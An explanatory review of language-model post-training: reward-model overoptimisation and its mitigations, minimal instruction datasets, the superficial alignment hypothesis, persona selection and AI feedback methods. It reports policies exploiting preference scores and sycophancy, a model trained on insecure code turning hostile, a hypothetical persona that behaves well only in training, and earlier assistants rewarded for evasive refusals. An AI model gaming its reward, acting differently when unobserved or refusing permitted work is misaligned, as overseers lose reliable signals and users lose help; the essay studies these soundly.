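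*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that annotators prefer sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant fraction of the time, and concludes that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. That seems too strong. More comparisons from the same labellers wouldn't help, but labellers who look up facts before choosing can learn that the agreeable answer is wrong. In the Skywork experiment, annotators who could search and run code produced much more useful labels than those who had only the two answers. The paper's argument is more convincing for matters of opinion, where there is nothing to look up.

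### Making do with the same comparisons

KL penalties, ensembles and pessimistic scoring all use the comparisons a developer already has, so they can limit the damage from a wrong score but can't show what people would have preferred.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with the KL penalty had a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence than one trained without it, but about the same gold score. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

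Stopping early still helps if a developer knows when to stop, but the preference score doesn't show when quality has peaked. Many penalties are also too weak to stop a policy in time. Bai and colleagues used a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001, and their KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty rarely lowered the reward by more than 0.1 points.

Developers can also limit how long they train against a preference score. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from Amazon that begins with supervised fine-tuning, then trains reasoning, coding and tool use with mostly checkable rewards. Training against preferences comes last because its reward is the easiest to exploit. This stage raised the model's score on difficult requests in Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1 to 89.1, and on creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0. The reasoning is sensible, but the gains don't show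 that the order matters, since they come from one sequence of stages.

An ensemble is a group of preference models that score the same answer. If developers train them differently, the models may disagree about unfamiliar answers, which is a sign that their scores are unreliable. Averaging the scores makes some use of this disagreement. Pessimistic scoring makes more use of it, by taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

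Suppose three preference models score a familiar answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one 0.2, 2.5 and 3.0. A policy trained on the average scores would favour the strange answer, 1.9 to 1.0. Pessimistic scoring uses the lowest score for each answer, so it would favour the familiar one, 0.9 to 0.2. But if the three models had learned that longer is better, they would all score a rambling answer too highly, and neither method would correct the error.

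Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested averaging and worst-case scoring over several rounds of training. Averaging the scores of preference models with 70 million parameters gave no significant improvement over using the newest model alone. Both methods worked much better with 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round they came close to the best method in the study, training one preference model on all the comparisons so far. However, the ensembles combined models from different rounds that had trained on different comparisons, so some of the benefit may come from the additional data.

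### Fresh comparisons on the current policy

Labellers' comparisons of the current policy's answers add information about what the policy writes now. If it has started to write 600-word explanations for children, labellers can reject them, and the next preference model can learn to penalize the extra length.

Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new preference models and policies. Reinforcement learning makes answers less varied, so they used several versions of the policy to keep the comparisons diverse. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final models to those trained without the weekly updates. They also preferred the final model's replies to ones by professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers caution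 that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

The final models had about 20% more data and better training settings, so this comparison alone can't show that fresh data caused the improvement. The experiment with equal-sized datasets is better evidence, because the policy trained on the mixed data still did better without either advantage. Only a third of that mixture came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, though, so the experiment supports collecting data from better models in general, not only from the latest policy.

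Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new preference model for each step, the gold score should increase by

β · d · log k.

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to the total distance. With the earlier values for reinforcement learning, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.5 to 3.5 at the distance where a single round peaks. The formula also implies that each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

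Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest that the gains from repeated rounds of training diminish quickly. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. After one round, the gold score dropped sharply to below its starting value when the KL divergence exceeded about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

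Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the preference model four times as much data. But a preference model trained only on the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than the first round's model. So the new comparisons helped because they covered the policy's current answers, not just because they added data.

Restarting each new policy from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. New comparisons can correct a preference model more easily than they can repair a policy that has already learned to exploit it. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous policy instead, it often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had become less varied, which left reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to reinforce.

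All the labels in this study came from a model that applied the same standard every time. Human labellers, however, can be fooled in the same way in every round. If they tend to choose flattering answers, having them compare the current policy's answers will keep rewarding flattery unless they also get a better way to judge those answers.

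## How little hand-written data is enough, and can models write it themselves?

Careful labelling and weekly rounds of new comparisons take a lot of human work. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by looking for the smallest set of examples that turns a base model into an assistant, and by having language models write the examples or judge the answers.

### From 80 answers to none

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried to change how GPT-3 handled sensitive subjects. They wrote down positions for it to follow, for example that beauty is subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each one in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered general subjects such as housing policy and machine learning, and the other ten covered subjects on which the model had done badly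 in an earlier round. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3 on the 80 question-answer pairs.

The models answered 40 new questions about sensitive subjects, and people who didn't know which model had written an answer rated how well it matched the positions. The fine-tuned models scored higher than plain GPT-3. They also scored higher than control models fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, so fine-tuning on good prose doesn't by itself explain the result. The largest models improved most. Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the small dataset affected answers well beyond the questions it covered. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the models extrapolated from similar views in their pretraining text. If so, the method may work poorly for cultures that appear rarely in that text.

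In 2022, Wang, Kordi and colleagues used a method called Self-Instruct to have GPT-3 write most of its own fine-tuning data. People wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. The researchers showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six from people and two from the model, and asked for more. They threw out new instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones, then had GPT-3 write examples for the rest. This produced 52,000 instructions. Of 200 that the researchers checked, 92% described a sensible task, but only 58% came with an acceptable answer. Fine-tuning on this data still raised GPT-3's score on a set of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. With so many wrong answers in the data, GPT-3 probably learned mainly to attempt the task it was given.

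A few months later, Stanford researchers used the same 175 tasks to get 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's instruction-trained models, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on them to make Alpaca. Alpaca relied on much more human work than the 175 tasks, because OpenAI had already used its labellers' work to train the model that wrote the examples.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. They wrote only 200 of the examples themselves and edited another 50 from a collection of research tasks. They selected the other 750 from highly rated posts on Stack Exchange, Reddit and the how-to site wikiHow, removing ones that didn't sound like an assistant.

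On 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time, and those of GPT-4 43% of the time. The comparison with DaVinci003 is less conclusive than it may seem, because the two models were built on different base models. The researchers also wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that the people who wrote the training and test prompts had been in contact, so the two sets share some assumptions.

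In a separate experiment with smaller models, Zhou and colleagues found that training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality, rather than unfiltered ones, raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. The varied Stack Exchange questions also led to higher grades than equally polished wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions. But training on up to 16 times as many examples did not raise the grades. ChatGPT did the grading, so the models may have improved in ways it did not detect.

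LIMA was much weaker on tasks for which it had few or no training examples. None of its 1,000 training examples was a conversation, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 conversations to the training set reduced failed replies from 15 out of 42 to 1 out of 46. The original set also included only 13 harmful or offensive requests, paired with full or partial refusals. LIMA gave safe answers to 80% of sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it often missed intent that the user only implied.

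*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, used even less data. Their method, URIAL, changes no parameters and puts a short set of instructions and three carefully styled examples before each request. On their own test, judged mainly by GPT-4, URIAL made strong base models about as good as some fine-tuned versions. Later work on a standard test of conversation found that it still fell behind fine-tuning.

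Lin and colleagues also compared each token in answers from the chat version of Llama 2 with what the base model would have predicted at that point. The base model ranked the same token first about 78% of the time and among its top three about 92% of the time. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as greetings and disclaimers. However, this comparison gives the base model everything the chat model has written so far. Even if only the first few tokens of a moon-landing answer differ, they can still determine whether the text is an answer or another exercise.

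In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues removed even the requests and fine-tuned Llama 2 on LIMA's answers alone. In head-to-head comparisons judged by a language model, this model beat one trained on the full pairs about 43% of the time, while the untouched base model won only about 2%. Models fine-tuned on one narrow task, such as writing poems, also learned to answer other requests, and gave a normal recipe when asked for one. Finally, they replaced training with three hand-written rules that made an answer more likely to end as it got longer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules, the base model won about a quarter of its comparisons with the model trained on the full pairs, so it must already have connected requests with suitable answers.

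### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test their superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment (here, instruction tuning and RLHF) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They infer that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

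If a small set of examples is enough, that doesn't prove the model already had the skill. The set might teach a new skill efficiently, or the test might reward style without requiring the skill. One of LIMA's own conversations shows the difference between style and skill. A user asked it to rewrite an essay about watching Apollo 11 land, and it wrote a well-formed story in which Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the moon before Neil Armstrong. It had described Armstrong's "famous first step" earlier in the same conversation, so it got the fact wrong despite having both the knowledge and the format.

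*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on 1,000 LIMA examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school maths or questions that require several facts. The specialised models did much better on their tasks. But when GPT-4o compared the maths answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the LIMA-tuned model more often, even though many of that model's answers were wrong, so LIMA's win rates are poor evidence about capabilities.

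Other work tries to separate changes in style from other changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the changes that affect only the last step, in which a model chooses its next token, and adds them to the base model. This was enough to make answers safe and non-toxic, but a gap remained on school maths and on a test of truthfulness. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models is stylistic, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

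Much of the disagreement comes from words like "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats", which the hypothesis leaves undefined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces them with a measure from information theory. In symbols,

C(T, s | M) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least s on task T with access to model M.

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to parameters, all of which count towards its length. Anthropic's 14 conversations take up about 27 kilobytes, LIMA's training set about 3 megabytes, and the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model about 14 gigabytes. Under the hypothesis, access to a pretrained model greatly shortens the program a task needs. Experiments can only give upper limits on the length of the shortest program, because nobody can be sure of having found it.

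The study applied this measure to SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B before pretraining, after pretraining and after post-training. The post-trained versions needed far shorter programs than the pretrained ones to reach the same strong performance. On this definition, pretraining can make a skill available, but post-training still adds a lot by storing in the parameters what a user would otherwise have to supply.

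*Represented but misread* (2026) looks inside models and finds that post-training largely preserved how they represented a text but changed how they used that representation to answer. In Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, less of the relevant information was available at the point where the model gives its answer. The paper concludes that the hypothesis holds for the representation of the text but not for the model as a whole.

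### Choosing a character

A small set of demonstrations could be enough if they work as evidence about who is writing. Suppose a base model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a text coming from a helpful expert, and each demonstration is twice as probable if the expert is writing than if someone else is. Each demonstration then doubles the odds that the writer is the expert. After 10 demonstrations the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The demonstrations only have to identify the expert, because the expert's knowledge is already in the model.

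Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, develop this idea into a general account of assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They say that many others had similar ideas before them. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict how a training example will affect the model, they ask what sort of character would give the answer in it.

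This explains why a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The answers were essentially the same in both cases, but someone who adds a security flaw is probably malicious if they do it secretly, and only following instructions if they were asked to.

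Researchers have also found a direction in a model's internal numbers that tracks how much it behaves like an assistant. The same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. This fits the selection account well, but Marks and colleagues warn that features which survive from pretraining may be easier to find and interpret than new ones.

Some results are harder to explain. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss. Heads meant Claude would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed Claude's predictions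 about text that the Assistant wasn't writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, but they also consider that the language model may have preferences of its own.

Marks and colleagues also have an explanation for strange mistakes. If an assistant says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the language model may be simulating a competent person badly. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because any unhuman behaviour could be attributed to a bad simulation. They are unsure how complete their account is. They cite small models that seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, and they expect much larger amounts of post-training to allow more behaviour that doesn't come from any character in the pretraining data.

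### What if the character didn't exist yet?

Post-training may select a character from the pretraining data, but nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that Anthropic's researchers had hardly any character to select in 2021. No general-purpose AI assistant existed, so there were no real transcripts of one. "Helpful, honest and harmless" and 14 short conversations left almost everything else about the character open, such as what it enjoys or how it reacts to teasing, and models had to make up the rest. People then published ChatGPT transcripts, along with news stories and complaints about it, and training on these filled in the character for later models.

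A reply to readers of *the void* adds that people chose many of the assistant's traits early on, perhaps without much thought. It proposes describing a complete person who happens to be helpful, instead of training for a few separate virtues.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of the essay but doubted that text about AI matters so much. In his example, more discussion of dangerous AI might shift the odds between a good and a bad character by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four. He expects post-training to have an influence many orders of magnitude larger. This is convincing if the two characters behave differently during training. But suppose the bad character gives the same answers as the good one in training and behaves badly only elsewhere. The training examples are then equally probable under both, and the factor of four survives however many examples there are. (Vivek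 Hebbar, another commenter, worries that real training may not follow this sort of probability calculation at all.)

One experiment supports a lasting effect. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Other readers of *the void* accepted that the assistant was underspecified but thought this mattered less. Between them, Richard Ngo and Chris Leong argued that people also start with vague identities and work out the details, and that developers now write much fuller descriptions of their models.

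This history makes recent small-seed experiments hard to interpret. The pretraining text for GPT-3, LLaMA and Llama 2 predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the early results can't depend much on chatbot transcripts. Newer base models are trained on text that includes a great many of them. Some developers also deliberately add instruction data to pretraining, as Alibaba reported doing for Qwen2. When a base model from 2026 turns into an assistant after a handful of examples, it may be using habits that labellers taught earlier assistants. A clean test would need a modern base model whose pretraining data contains no assistant transcripts.

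### Having models judge the answers

Demonstrations are only part of the human work, and developers have also replaced people's comparisons. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), did this for harmlessness:

1. An assistant that people had already trained to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. The researchers show it a principle, chosen at random from 16, and ask it to criticise its answer and write a better one. They repeat this several times.
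3. They fine-tune a base model on the revised answers and on ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model reads a principle and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
5. A preference model trains on these machine judgements of harmlessness together with human judgements of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning follows as usual.

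Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as helpful. It was also less evasive and more likely to explain why it objected to a request. Some of this improvement could come from a better standard for judging answers, rather than from having a model apply it. Human labelers had rewarded flat refusals in Anthropic's earlier data, while several of the new principles asked for answers that were harmless without being preachy. The crowdworkers in the new tests were also told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

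In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two sources of labels more directly. A large PaLM 2 model read each pair of answers in both orders, because it tended to favour one position, and the researchers averaged its two judgements. They then fitted one preference model to these labels, fitted another to human labels, and used each to train a small policy. People judged the results. The first two rows show how often they preferred each policy to the SFT model, and the last shows how often they considered an answer harmless:

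| Task | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful conversation | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless conversation | 88% | 76% |

The SFT model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. For summaries and helpfulness, the differences between AI and human labels were too small to matter. The judge was much larger than the policy, so the policy might have been learning from a better model rather than from the feedback itself. But when the judge was the same size as the policy, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time.

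Self-rewarding models use the same model as policy and judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta (2024) started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it both to answer requests and to score answers out of five. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The improved model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

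Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% before the first of these rounds to 15.4% and then 20.4%. It also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. But its average answer grew from about 1,100 characters to 2,550, so GPT-4's bias towards long answers may have inflated its win rate. Two extra rounds are too few to show whether a model can keep improving when no outside judge corrects its errors.

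All three methods still used a good deal of human work:

| Method | What people supplied |
| --- | --- |
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles, sample criticisms and revisions, about 42,000 harmful prompts, about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons |
| RLAIF | Instructions for the judge, Reddit posts with their summaries, prompts from earlier human conversations |
| Self-rewarding models | 3,200 demonstrations and about 1,600 example judgements, both from a volunteer project, and a scoring guide |

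The main change is that people write principles rather than judge answers one pair at a time. One principle can settle hundreds of thousands of pairs, and it will settle some of them wrongly if its writer made a mistake. In a later test, Anthropic gave the judge a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. For its largest models, this was enough to produce an assistant that was harmless in many respects, although longer lists gave finer control over particular behaviours. A principle this short specifies little, so much of the standard the judge applies must come from its own training. Christian and colleagues' results on freedom and love suggest that judges from two different model families might apply the same principle differently.

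### What people still write

Anthropic's own seed is now about five times as long as the 14 conversations. It is a constitution for Claude of roughly 23,000 words, published in January 2026, which describes a character in detail and gives reasons for most of its instructions. Anthropic says that Claude uses it to generate training conversations, write answers that fit it, and rank possible answers, so a model produces demonstrations and comparisons from a description that people wrote.

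Marks and colleagues see the constitution partly as an attempt to create a kind of character that fiction lacks, such as an AI that is comfortable with being switched off. This is close to what nostalgebraist recommended. LIMA handled ordinary requests with far less guidance on character, so an assistant doesn't necessarily need the constitution's 23,000 words. The length makes more sense as a way to settle difficult cases in advance rather than leave them to the model or its pretraining data.

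Amazon's Rufus-Air shows that a developer in 2026 can train a model without collecting new human annotations. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned an open base model on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, many of which contain answers from other language models. For the final stage, preference training, they took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, the public version of the conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had in 2021 and 2022.

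They used only the prompts from the old data, not the answers or people's choices between them. The policy wrote new answers, and an open preference model from Skywork scored them, with a penalty for excessive length. Newer prompts worked less well. The preference model couldn't consistently score answers to the longer and more complex requests in HelpSteer3, so the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The old prompts also needed filtering, because training on the unfiltered set made the model noticeably worse at coding.

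So Rufus-Air still depends on two earlier groups of people. Crowdworkers wrote its final prompts, mostly while talking to a model that Anthropic had built from 14 hand-written conversations. Skywork's annotators helped check the training data for the preference model that provides Rufus-Air's reward.
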